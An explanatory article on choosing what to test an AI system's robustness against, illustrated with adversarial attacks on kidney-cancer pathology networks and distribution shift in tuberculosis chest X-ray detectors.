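# How use case, data and model determine what an AI system's robustness should be tested against

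## What robustness testing measures and why context matters

An artificial intelligence (AI) system's robustness is its ability to maintain its performance when its inputs or operating conditions change in specified ways. A robustness test makes such a change on purpose and measures the effect on performance. Developers run these tests because good results on ordinary test data do not always carry over to real use. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023), a philosophical analysis of robustness, describes a model for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The model did as well as certified ophthalmologists during training, but in a clinical field study in Thailand it could not grade many of the photographs because the lighting was not ideal.

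Nobody can test a system against every possible change, and most changes do not matter for a given product. Fog matters for a car's camera but not for a program that scores loan applications. Someone therefore has to choose what to test against. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), a paper on European AI regulation, argues that the use case, the data and the model should guide this choice, and calls them the contextual drivers of robustness. The use case covers the application domain, the task and the environment where the system will work.

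### The basic measure

A perturbation is a specified change to a system's input or operating conditions, such as fog, a typing error or a different scanner. Its severity is its strength on a stated scale. Clean performance, the baseline, is the system's performance on unperturbed test data. The threshold is the largest loss of performance, or the lowest performance, that the tester will accept under the perturbation.

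A claim of robustness can be checked only if it specifies the system, the performance it must maintain, and the type and severity of change it must withstand. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026), which combines a review of the auditing literature with a survey of practitioners, gives the example of an image classifier that must keep a stated minimum accuracy when test images carry random noise of a stated severity. A classifier that copes with noise may still fail in fog, and the paper notes that evidence from one type of change does not establish robustness under another.

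The simplest measure is a subtraction:

loss = clean performance − perturbed performance

The system passes if the loss stays within the threshold. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) describes this measure in a draft standard on statistical methods for neural networks, circulated for comment in December 2025. The draft requires the tester to set the threshold before the assessment, based on the task, the use case and existing good practice. A tester who already knew the loss could always choose a threshold high enough for the system to pass.

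Suppose a traffic-sign recogniser identifies 94% of signs correctly on clean images, and its developer will accept a drop in accuracy of at most 5 percentage points.

| Condition | Accuracy | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 94% | baseline | |
| Fog | 90% | 4 points | pass |
| Night | 78% | 16 points | fail |

Whether a system passes depends on several choices, including how the threshold is defined. The recogniser in the table misreads 10 signs in a hundred in fog instead of 6, and it passes. It might have failed if the developer had set a limit on the growth of errors, which rose by two thirds. A system can also lose little performance in fog and still perform poorly. A recogniser that scores 80% on clean images and 78% in fog loses only 2 points, but it reads fewer foggy signs correctly than the one in the table. A tester may therefore prefer to set a minimum level of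 performance, either instead of a limit on the loss or alongside it.

Sample size also matters. If the developer tested 500 clean images and a separate 500 foggy ones, the 95% margin of error on the 4-point loss would be about 3.4 points either way, so the true loss could be above or below the threshold. With 10,000 images in each set, the margin would be less than one point, and the whole range would stay within the threshold. The 90% figure applies only to fog as severe as that in the test set, so thicker fog would need a separate test.

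### Inside and outside the domain of use

Whether the night result counts against the recogniser depends on what the developer built it for. The domain of use is the range of inputs and conditions that the developer intends the system to handle. ISO distinguishes robustness inside this domain, which includes rare and awkward conditions, from robustness outside it. Its example is a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany, where background speech and a cheap microphone are perturbations inside the domain and Austrian German is outside it. A developer may still test the system on Austrian speakers, and users can learn from the result what to expect if they use the system for a purpose it was not designed for.

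The same reasoning applies to the signs. The recogniser's 78% result at night is a failure if the product must work after dark, but only information for users if the product is meant for daytime use, because night is then outside its domain of use. The network is the same in both cases, and it is not robust to darkness in either.

Developers can therefore define the domain narrowly to exclude whatever the system does badly. But the exclusion has to be enforced, because a daylight-only recogniser that keeps running after sunset will misread signs. In its draft, ISO partly addresses this by asking organisations to define and document the domain, and to collect data during operation to check that the conditions of use still match those of the validation. The draft also allows a system to achieve robustness by organisational means, for example by detecting a condition it cannot handle and passing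 control to a human operator. The tester then has to measure how reliably the system detects darkness as well as how accurately it reads signs.

The boundary can also depend on proportions. ISO describes a speech recogniser intended for equal numbers of men and women. If 80% of the actual speakers are men, each recording is still of a familiar kind, but overall performance may differ from the test result.

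### Natural and adversarial perturbations

A natural perturbation, such as fog, a worn sensor or a change in the patients who visit a hospital, arises without anyone intending to mislead the system. An adversarial perturbation is a change someone computes or chooses to make the system err. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026), a study of testing software, points out that an attacker can also cause such a shift. The term is nonetheless often treated as a synonym for natural perturbation.

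Freiesleben and Grote point out that the model itself can also cause shift. If a hospital uses a model to decide which patients to treat first, some groups may stay away, and the patient population will then differ from the one in the training data. They observe that an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus may have no reason to fear attackers but good reason to worry about this kind of feedback. Attacks can be a central concern for makers of self-driving cars.

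Natural and adversarial perturbations also call for different calculations. To test for fog, the tester takes a sample of foggy images and computes the average performance. To test for attacks, the tester looks for the worst change to each image within some limit. In the usual formulation the attacker starts with an image x whose correct label is y, and searches for the change δ that

maximises L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ < ε.

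Here ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, ε is the largest size allowed, and L is the model's loss function, which grows as the prediction gets worse. The limit ε therefore serves as the severity. The tester then reports the share of images that the model misclassifies after the search.

Such a figure can easily overstate a model's robustness, because the search is approximate and may miss a damaging change. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) counts 18 proposed defences that later and better attacks showed to be weaker than their inventors had reported.

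Methods for assessing robustness fall into three broad families. Statistical methods estimate robustness from a system's performance on a sample of perturbed inputs, as in the signs example. They can cover a wide range of conditions but may miss an input on which the system fails. Formal methods prove mathematically that a property holds for every input in a defined region, though Tamponi and colleagues caution that these proofs require restrictive assumptions. Empirical methods rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement, as when engineers watch the system in a field trial.

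### From tiny changes to realistic ones

Much of the current interest in robustness goes back to 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues altered images that a leading neural network had classified correctly. The changes to the pixels were so slight that a person would typically see no difference, but the network gave the altered images different labels. The researchers found these changes by searching for ones that increased the network's error, rather than by adding random noise. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

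Many papers on defences followed, and much of this work was presented as security research. Gilmer and colleagues reviewed it five years later and found that well over fifty papers used roughly the same rules, under which the attacker receives an image drawn at random from the data and may alter it only within a small limit ε. They objected that hardly any real attacker works under such rules.

The best-known motivating example was a stop sign altered so subtly that self-driving cars would misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a person who wants to cause a crash can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down. Either method works in any light and from any angle, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, and some junctions lack a sign they should have, so a car has to cope with missing stop signs even if nobody attacks it. A tester who starts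 from the use case would therefore give missing signs much higher priority than subtly altered ones.

Gilmer and colleagues then asked what attackers in existing settings must preserve. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to keep the match watchable, but can crop the picture or film a television screen because the audience will put up with it. A spammer only has to deliver the advertisement and can compose the message from scratch. Someone banned from a building can wear any disguise that does not make the guards suspicious. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition can show it anything. They could find no compelling example of an attacker who must make a change that no human could detect.

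They describe their scenarios as sketches, and they accept that there are reasons to study tiny perturbations that have nothing to do with security. Such tests can therefore still be useful, but by their argument, anyone who presents them as evidence of security should name at least one plausible attacker whom the rules describe. Measuring severity by the size of a change in pixel values is also a problem, because moving an image sideways by one pixel is barely visible but, for most images, is a large change on the usual mathematical scales.

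Freiesleben and Grote extended the demand for specificity from attacks to robustness in general. In their account, it makes no sense to call a system robust without further detail, because robustness is a relation with four parts. The target is the thing that should stay stable, usually the performance of the system in use. The modifier is the thing that changes. The domain is the set of changes under consideration, and the tolerance is the amount by which the target may move. They write the definition as follows. A target T is robust to a modifier M, in a domain D and with tolerance α, if and only if

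d(T, T | do(M) = m) ≤ α for all m in D.

Here do(M) = m means that someone sets the modifier M to the value m, as an experimenter would, and d measures the distance between the target's values before and after. In the sign example, T is accuracy, M is the viewing condition and α is 5 points. If D contains only fog, the distance is 4 and the recogniser is robust. Adding night to D makes the recogniser not robust on the same measurements, because the distance for night is 16 and the definition's "for all" requires every condition in D to pass.

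The definition differs slightly from the subtraction given earlier because a distance has no sign. An unexpected gain of 10 points would also count as instability, whereas the subtraction counts only losses, which are what matter for most products.

The tolerance also depends on the application. Freiesleben and Grote would set a much lower tolerance for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that filters emails from fraudulent academic publishers. They suggest deciding which changes belong in the domain by asking whether the data in use resemble the training data, whether the data drift over time, whether anyone adapts to the model to defeat it, and whether the model's predictions alter the environment. These questions help, but they are too general to give the tester a list of perturbations.

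### The three contextual drivers

Tamponi and colleagues start from the common definition, also used in international standards, that a robust system maintains its performance under any circumstances. No system could meet that definition if it were taken literally. A more modest version holds that small changes in input should cause only small changes in output, but it leaves open which changes and outputs matter and how small the changes must be. Each answer depends on the particular system. Tamponi and colleagues sort these answers into "robustness of what" and "robustness to what".

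"Robustness of what" refers to the aspect of performance that has to remain stable, which determines the choice of metric. A filter that selects videos for children should have high precision, meaning that nearly all the videos it lets through are harmless, even if it blocks some harmless ones. A system for spotting shoplifters may need high recall, meaning that it catches most of them, and the shop may accept false alarms. A perturbation could make the video filter let through more harmful videos and block fewer harmless ones without changing its overall accuracy, so a test that reported only accuracy would miss the problem.

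"Robustness to what" concerns the perturbations, and here the three drivers come in.

The use case comes first because it describes the conditions in which the system will work and the harm its errors can do. For healthcare, Tamponi and colleagues mention patients who have illnesses besides the one of interest, and computed tomography scans that vary with scanner model, patient size and radiation dose. A developer can list most of these conditions before choosing a model by asking who will use the system, on whom and with what equipment.

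They argue that data matters because of its type, quantity and quality. The type determines what form a perturbation can take. Noise, blur or bad weather can degrade an image, while a text can change at the level of the character, word or sentence. *TestifAI* (2026), a method for testing deep learning systems, uses almost entirely different perturbations for the two types: noise, brightness, compression and contrast for image classifiers, and synonyms, typing errors, contractions and punctuation for a language model.

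The amount of training data can affect robustness indirectly, through the choice of model. With little data, a developer may have to use a simple model such as a decision tree, since neural networks need more examples. Large and varied training sets also tend to make a system less sensitive to variation. Data quality can affect the test results as well. Tamponi and colleagues cite research on adversarial training, in which developers train a model on adversarial examples to harden it. When the training data are of low quality, the hardened model can look more robust than it is, because testers have tried it only against weaker attacks.

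Tamponi and colleagues argue that the model matters because different models are sensitive to different changes. They divide the model into the learning method, the architecture and the training settings. One of their examples is batch normalisation, which rescales the values passing through a network during training. It usually improves accuracy, but in some models it also makes adversarial attacks more effective. They also suggest that a developer who expects non-linear perturbations might choose a k-nearest-neighbours classifier over a simple linear one. A k-nearest-neighbours classifier labels a case based on the most similar known cases.

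The paper's discussion of the use case is mostly about which perturbations a system will meet, while much of its discussion of the model is about how to build a system that withstands them, rather than what to test. Freiesleben and Grote distinguish testing, which checks whether a finished model meets a standard, from improvement, which changes the model so that it will. The advice about k-nearest neighbours belongs to improvement. The finding about batch normalisation is relevant to both, since a tester who knows that a network uses the technique has a reason to test it more thoroughly against attacks. The drivers also overlap, because the use case limits what data a developer can collect and the data limit which models are practical.

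Once the drivers have narrowed down the perturbations, Tamponi and colleagues turn to tests, metrics and benchmarks. A test applies the perturbations. In metamorphic testing, for example, the tester changes an input in a way that has a known consequence for the output, then checks whether the output is as expected. A typing error, for instance, should leave the meaning of a sentence unchanged. A metric then measures the difference between the clean and the perturbed results. The metric for classifiers is often the AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Benchmarks let developers compare models under shared conditions. RobustBench covers adversarial attacks and WILDS covers distribution shift, so a developer has to know which kind of perturbation matters before either is useful.

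Tamponi and colleagues admit that this procedure does not yield a unique list, since the environment can produce disturbances that nobody foresaw. For a similar reason, ISO's draft recommends building the list in two stages. Early in development, the tester breaks the domain of use down into conditions such as weather, lighting and road surface. Later, the tester collects failures from the field and adds the perturbations that the first list missed.

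The evidence for the framework is thin so far. *Lost in Vagueness* is a conceptual paper without experiments. It illustrates its claim by comparing two published disease detectors that received very different tests, and it proposes a layered system of European standards. The comparison does not show that the drivers caused the difference in testing, because the two teams may have been interested in different questions.

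A driver (the use case, the data or the model) can determine a robustness test in four ways. It can make a perturbation likely, as a car's use on open roads makes fog likely. It can decide what form the perturbation takes, since fog reduces contrast in a camera image but is only a word to a system that reads written weather reports. It can make the system vulnerable, as when the training images all come from clear days. It can also decide which test is feasible, since a proof that covers every input in a region may be feasible for a small network but not for a large one. Learning more from a case therefore requires identifying which of these effects, if any, each driver had.

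## Detecting kidney cancer on tissue slides

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by examining thin slices of tissue under a microscope. A laboratory first stains the slice, usually with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which turn cell nuclei blue-purple and the surrounding material pink. A scanner can then turn the slide into a large digital image. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks on such images and then attacked them. Tamponi and colleagues include this work as one of the two disease detectors they compare, alongside one for tuberculosis. Every patient had a kidney tumour, so the networks classified the tumour as clear cell, chromophobe or papillary rather than detecting whether cancer was present.

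The researchers trained a network on slides from 897 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection, and tested it on slides from 249 patients in Aachen, Germany. They cut each slide into square tiles 512 pixels wide, removed blurry tiles, adjusted the colours to a common standard and kept 100 tiles at random. They labelled each tile with its slide's diagnosis and averaged the network's tile scores to predict the diagnosis for the slide.

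The study compared two kinds of network. The convolutional network, a ResNet, passes small filters over the image and builds up from local patterns such as edges. The vision transformer cuts the image into patches and can relate any patch to any other. On clean test slides, the ResNet reached an AUROC of 0.960 and the transformer 0.958, a difference well within chance. A developer with only these two figures would have no reason to prefer either network.

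### How a gradient attack works

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss L. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, does this in one step. The attacker feeds in a tile x with its correct subtype y and computes the gradient ∇ₓL(x, y). For every colour value in the tile, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every value by the full permitted amount ε in the harmful direction:

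x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

For a small ε, the loss rises by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. A colour tile 512 pixels square has 786,432 values, so changes that each have almost no effect can add up to a wrong diagnosis. Random noise of the same size is much less harmful because it moves only about half the values in the direction that raises the loss, so the effects largely cancel.

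FGSM relies on the gradient at the original image, but the gradient changes as the image changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))), starting from x₀ = x

The projection Π keeps each value within ε of where it started. For example, if a colour value starts at 0.500, with ε = 0.010 and α = 0.004, three upward steps would take it to 0.512, so the projection returns it to 0.510. The next step may go down if the gradient has changed sign.

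FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks, meaning the attacker needs the network's weights. The Square attack is a black-box attack. It alters square regions at random positions and keeps the alterations that work, so it needs only the network's outputs. AutoAttack runs several attacks, including versions of PGD and Square, and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds.

### The two networks under attack

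Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues ran their main tests with PGD at ε = 0.00025, 0.00075 and 0.0015. A doctor who viewed attacked tiles without knowing the attack strength began to notice noise only at about 0.19 for attacks on the ResNet and 0.13 for attacks on the transformer, roughly a hundred times the strongest attack in the main tests. These thresholds are estimates from one observer and three tiles.

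The table gives the AUROC for kidney subtypes. "Hardened" networks had undergone adversarial training with PGD.

| Network | Clean | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| Vision transformer | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| Hardened ResNet | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| Hardened transformer | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |

At the highest attack strength, the ordinary ResNet did worse than chance because the attacker knew the correct answers and pushed each tile away from them. The researchers repeated the experiment on stomach cancer, a harder task with two subtypes and only 191 training patients. The ResNet's AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.000 on this task, meaning it ranked every pair of cases the wrong way round.

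The researchers also measured how often each attack changed the network's prediction on a sample of 450 kidney tiles. They added a third network, BiT, which is a convolutional network with more weights than the ResNet and more pretraining data. These are the success rates at ε = 0.0015, before any hardening:

| Attack | ResNet | BiT | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 46.0% | 46.0% | 12.9% |
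| PGD | 50.2% | 45.6% | 14.4% |
| Square | 24.0% | 15.8% | 3.1% |
| AutoAttack | 48.7% | 56.9% | 13.3% |

The paper's abstract calls transformers "orders of magnitude more robust", which is too strong. In this table, attacks on the ResNet succeed between three and eight times as often as attacks on the transformer. At ε = 0.1, a perturbation the doctor still could not see, PGD succeeded almost as often against the transformer (61% of tiles) as against the ResNet (64%).

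Adversarial training also narrowed the difference between the ResNet and the transformer. It barely lowered the ResNet's performance on clean slides and raised its AUROC under the strongest attack from 0.429 to 0.932. The hardened ResNet scored slightly higher than the hardened transformer at every attack strength in the first table, though the tile-level success rates were more mixed. How a developer trains the network can therefore matter as much as its architecture.

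The protection also did not extend to AdvDrop, an attack that removes fine detail from an image instead of adding noise. AdvDrop succeeded on 69 to 76% of tiles against the hardened ResNet, compared with 56 to 69% against the ordinary one. The researchers also tried dual batch normalisation, which keeps separate normalisation statistics for clean and attacked images. It protected well against PGD but did not improve on ordinary adversarial training. They caution that both defences require precise knowledge of the attack.

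### Why the transformer held up better

If the transformer was robust because of its size or its larger pretraining set, BiT should have been somewhat robust too, but under most attacks it was about as vulnerable as the ResNet or more so. Batch normalisation, which Tamponi and colleagues name as a possible source of vulnerability, is unlikely to explain the transformer's advantage either, because BiT's published design doesn't use it.

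Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues offer a two-part explanation. The transformer works on whole patches, so its features contain less low-level information such as lines and edges, and fine noise disturbs them less. They found that its gradients were consistently smaller than the ResNet's, so by the formula above, the same ε adds less to the loss. They also found that in the transformer's internal representation, tiles of the same subtype lay closer together and different subtypes lay further apart than in the ResNet's, so an attack had to move a tile further to change its predicted subtype.

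Small gradients can also cause a gradient attack to miss inputs that the network would misclassify, making the network look more robust than it is. But the Square attack, which uses no gradients, also succeeded far less often against the transformer, so a failed search is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The evidence for the researchers' own explanation is still only an association, since they did not alter the gradients and the representations separately.

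### Why weak attacks overstate robustness

An attack may not find the worst permitted change, so a model's accuracy under that attack is only an upper limit on its accuracy under the best possible attack.

*Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on classifiers built on pathology foundation models. Such a model is a large network, usually a vision transformer, trained on a huge collection of unlabelled tissue images. It converts a tile into a list of numbers called an embedding, and developers train a small classifier on these embeddings for each new task. A classifier built on the model UNI2-h identified colorectal tissue types with 97.4% accuracy. The researchers then added the same noise pattern to every image. A pattern made with FGSM cut the accuracy to 67.2%, and one made with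 their own method, which builds on PGD, cut it to 12.3%. Noise fitted to each image separately reduced it to zero on those images. A tester who used only FGSM would have overestimated the system's accuracy under attack by a factor of five.

The large difference in attack strength may explain why these results for UNI2-h, a transformer, seem to contradict the 2022 study. Wang and colleagues set ε to 20, apparently on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which is about fifty times the strongest of the three main attacks on the kidney networks. At that strength, the kidney transformer had probably lost most of its advantage too.

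RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defences against attacks, runs AutoAttack on every model under fixed limits, which addresses the problem of weak tests and makes defences comparable. Its best-known ranking uses small everyday photographs and an ε of 8/255 (about 0.031). Neither the images nor the attack strength matches the kidney study, so a high rank is weak evidence that a defence would work on tissue slides.

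### Would anyone attack such a system?

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues justify their tests by the stakes, since a wrong diagnosis can kill, but this doesn't explain why anyone would alter an image. Finlayson and colleagues proposed a financial motive in *Science* in 2019. Health systems pay according to diagnoses and procedures, some providers already exaggerate their claims, and insurers have reason to check claims with algorithms. A provider who submits an image for such a check has both a reason to alter it and legitimate access to it. For instance, an insurer might pay for an expensive drug only if software confirms a particular tumour subtype.

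The argument is plausible for automated claims checks but weaker for a tool that helps a pathologist name the subtype, because the pathologist can look at the slide. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues acknowledge this and expect more serious consequences from systems that predict a patient's response to treatment, because a pathologist cannot check such a prediction and the harm appears only later.

Gilmer and colleagues' point about the bag over the stop sign also applies, since a dishonest provider could submit another patient's slide instead. The main attacks in the kidney study also seem too small to survive being saved in an ordinary image file, which has 256 levels per colour. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as the figures suggest, even the strongest of the three moved a value by less than half of one level, so rounding would remove the change. The attacker would have to alter the numbers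 inside the hospital's software after it had loaded the image, and anyone with that access could change the diagnosis directly.

The 2026 attack avoids some of these obstacles. Its changes are large enough to survive in a saved file, and the attacker does not need the target's weights. The pattern that Wang and colleagues computed on UNI2-h also cut the accuracy of another foundation model, Virchow2, from 97.2% to 25.5%. They imagine an adversary who targets a particular patient but do not explain why such a person would choose this method. They present the work as "ethical hacking".

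### Worst-case tests without an attacker

Searching for the worst case can be worthwhile even if nobody will attack the system. Robustness in Freiesleben and Grote's sense must hold for every change in the domain, so good average performance does not establish it. A model may handle most staining but fail at one balance of the two dyes. If a laboratory produces that balance, its patients will get bad results every day. A worst-case search can find this failure before the laboratory encounters it.

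Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, apply this idea to tissue images. They replace the attacker's freedom to alter every pixel with changes that a laboratory or scanner could cause, each controlled by a few parameters φ, such as a blur radius or the stain coefficients. For each tile, their software looks for the setting that

maximises L(f(T(x; φ)), y), subject to d(φ, φ₀) ≤ ε.

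T applies the change, f is the model, and φ₀ is the setting that leaves the tile unchanged. ε now limits how much the staining or blur may change. The researchers repeat the search over a range of limits and average the resulting AUROCs to get one score for each model and type of change.

One study tested twelve foundation models and two ResNets on four sets of tissue images. Noise, brightness changes and image compression did the most damage, with scores of roughly 0.4 to 0.6. Staining changes came next, at 0.6 to 0.75, and blur, rotation, cropping and zoom did the least damage, at 0.8 to 1.0. The foundation models generally did better than the ResNets, and increasing model size beyond about 300 to 600 million weights brought little benefit.

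The order of the three groups is somewhat uncertain. The software uses gradients to search for the worst noise but tries settings at random for rotation and cropping, so part of the apparent tolerance for rotation may come from a weaker search. The researchers also rescale each type of change to run from 0 to 1, so the comparison depends on the maximum they chose for each. The staining scores are probably lower than any single laboratory would see, because the search finds a separate worst stain for each tile, while a real laboratory stains its slides in much the same way.

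### Staining, scanners and hospitals

A developer who begins with the use case would test these ordinary differences first, because every new hospital brings some. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) lists staining procedures, scanner hardware, surgical techniques and laboratory protocols among the causes. The kidney study did test its model on slides from a new hospital, in Aachen. But the researchers had already standardised the colours and removed blurry tiles, and they report no AUROC for new slides from the training hospitals, so it is unknown how much performance the model lost because of the change of hospital.

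An older benchmark, *WILDS* (2020), measures that kind of loss directly. It includes a task adapted from the CAMELYON17 challenge, recognising breast cancer that has spread to lymph nodes. The data come from 50 annotated slides at five hospitals. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), a model trains on 302,436 small patches from 30 slides at three hospitals. It is then tested on 33,560 other patches from those slides and on 85,054 patches from 10 slides at a hospital not included in training.

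This test is less precise than it looks, because all 85,054 patches come from ten slides at one hospital and amount to far fewer independent observations. Another hospital might give a quite different result. The familiar patches also come from slides that the model saw in training, so any drop in accuracy between the two sets combines the effects of a new hospital and new slides.

Recent work on foundation models looks for the source of such losses in the embeddings. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, took 2,000 tiles covering five cancer types from five medical centres and ran them through ten foundation models. For each tile they found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings, then computed

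robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type ÷ neighbours from the same centre,

with both counts summed over all tiles. If a tile typically had 30 neighbours of its own cancer type and 40 from its own centre, the index would be 0.75. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, with 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, and a simple classifier could name the centre from its embeddings with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 83% for the cancer type. When a nearest-neighbour classifier using Phikon-v2 got the cancer type wrong, the closest misleading tile came from the same centre as the test tile in more than 95% of cases. Chance would give 20%.

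Eighteen months later, pathology foundation models still carried this signal. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) tested 20 of them on lymph node tiles and identified the source hospital with a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over hospitals) of 91 to 100%. The same test on a network trained on ordinary photographs gave 91%, so the signal is evidently strong in the images themselves and does not depend on training with tissue.

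Traces of the source hospital in a slide do no harm unless the classifier uses them. If one hospital contributes mostly malignant training cases and another mostly benign ones, a classifier can score well by recognising the hospital, but it will then fail wherever hospital and diagnosis are not correlated in the same way. The training data determine whether this shortcut is available, and the choice of model affects how likely the classifier is to learn it.

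To measure the risk that a classifier relies on differences between hospitals instead of signs of disease, Grisi and colleagues compared two distances for every tile: the distance to the nearest tiles with the same diagnosis from other hospitals, and the distance to the nearest tiles with a different diagnosis from the same hospital. The resulting margin lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when the first distance is smaller. Models with higher margins tended to lose less performance when the researchers let a classifier use the hospital as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

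*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, is more reassuring. It tested seven models on slides with deliberately varied staining and scanning. Several foundation models performed well, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied stains. Results for hospital signals can differ from results for staining alone, because slides from different hospitals differ in more than colour.

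### When the architecture does not settle the matter

The tissue models provide little evidence that a tester can judge a network's robustness from its architecture, although the kidney study might suggest this. Hibou-L, UNI and Phikon-v2 are all vision transformers, and they had negative median margins in the lymph node test, meaning that the hospital usually outweighed the diagnosis. The ranking also depends on the perturbation. Phikon-v2 was among the best models in Yajnik and colleagues' worst-case tests but came eighteenth out of 20 on the hospital margin.

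Nor can a tester rely on the clean score. These four models from Grisi and colleagues separate tumour from normal tissue equally well:

| Model | Tumour accuracy | Hospital accuracy | Median margin | Tiles with no positive margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.20 | 22.5% |
| CONCHv1.5 | 97.1% | 91.3% | 0.19 | 17.4% |
| Hibou-B | 97.3% | 99.9% | −0.09 | 73.7% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | −0.44 | 99.3% |

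*A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* reports a similar result for models that detect microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of some bowel cancers. The models' robustness to staining variation only partly followed their overall performance. Pale staining usually reduced performance slightly, but some models did better with it.

The four models in the table differ in their training data and methods, which could account for the spread. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) removed those differences in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained networks with the same architecture on the same data and changed only the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. The networks scored almost the same on ordinary test data, which lack the cases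 that would tell them apart, but differed noticeably in stress tests, for example on retinal photographs from a type of camera absent from the training set. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently in use.

The kidney study shows a small sign of the same effect. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues trained each network five times with different seeds. Across the five runs, the standard deviation of the transformer's AUROC was 0.010 on clean slides and 0.032 under the strongest of the three PGD attacks. Knowing that a network is a transformer can help a tester decide which attacks to try first, but a test result applies only to the trained network that was tested. A developer who retrains the network, even on the same slides, needs to run the tests again.

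## Detecting tuberculosis on chest X-rays from another country

The second disease detector in Tamponi and colleagues' comparison looks for signs of tuberculosis (TB), an infectious disease that mainly affects the lungs. Screening programmes use chest X-rays to decide who needs further tests, and many of the countries with the most TB have too few specialists to read the images. Software could help, but its developers may have trained it on X-rays from another country.

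Sathitratanacheewin, Sunanta and Pongpirul (2020), in *Deep learning for automated classification of tuberculosis-related chest X-Ray*, trained a convolutional network, Inception V3, on X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China. They tested it on other Shenzhen images and on ChestX-ray8, a collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

### What the Shenzhen network lost

The Shenzhen collection has 662 images, 326 with signs of TB and 336 normal. The researchers held back 10% of them, about 66 images, for the test, according to Sathitratanacheewin and Pongpirul's 2018 preprint of the study. The NIH collection has 112,120 images, of which 51,760 show at least one of 14 abnormalities, such as pneumonia, a hernia or an enlarged heart.

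| Test images | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen, used in training | 0.985 | not reported | not reported |
| Shenzhen, held out | 0.850 | 72% | 82% |
| NIH | 0.705 | not reported | not reported |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the software does not flag. Both depend on the cut-off score above which the software flags an image, which is 0.90 here.

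The network's AUROC had already dropped by 0.134, to 0.850, on new images from its own hospital, almost as much as the further 0.145 it lost on the NIH images. The second loss is also uncertain, because the hospital test set had only about 33 images of each kind, which gives the 0.850 a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.09 either way.

A bigger problem is that the NIH images have no label for TB. The researchers counted all 14 abnormalities as positive, so the 0.705 measures how well the network separates abnormal images from normal ones. A perfect TB detector could do badly on this test. If 2% of the abnormal images showed TB and the detector gave every other image the same low score, its AUROC would be about 0.51. The network's sensitivity to TB in American patients is unknown.

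At the same cut-off, the network flagged 36.5% of the abnormal NIH images, about 18,900, as TB. The researchers suspect overdiagnosis, since many signs of TB also appear in other lung diseases.

### Separating the causes

The move from Shenzhen to the NIH changed the patients, the equipment, the mix of other diseases and the meaning of the labels at once, so the study cannot separate their effects. Other studies give some idea of the effect each change can have.

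A TB detection program's accuracy can depend heavily on the patients. *Optimising computer aided detection to identify intra-thoracic tuberculosis on chest x-ray* tested one such program, CAD4TB, on South African children. Judged against a consensus of expert readers, its AUROC was only 0.58, which rose to 0.72 after the researchers fine-tuned it on 445 X-rays from children. However, a new country need not cause failure. In *Deep learning for detecting pulmonary tuberculosis via chest radiography* (2021), a system trained on X-rays from nine countries reached a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 79%, compared with averages of 75% and 84% for radiologists based in India.

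The effect of equipment is harder to isolate. *Deep Feature Learning from a Hospital-Scale Chest X-ray Dataset* (2019) notes that the Shenzhen images came from digital radiography machines, while those in another public TB collection, Montgomery, came from computed radiography machines, which record and process images differently. But the collections also contain different patients, so a drop in performance from one to the other could have causes other than the machines. To separate the two, a tester would have to image the same patients on both machines, or simulate one machine's output from the other's.

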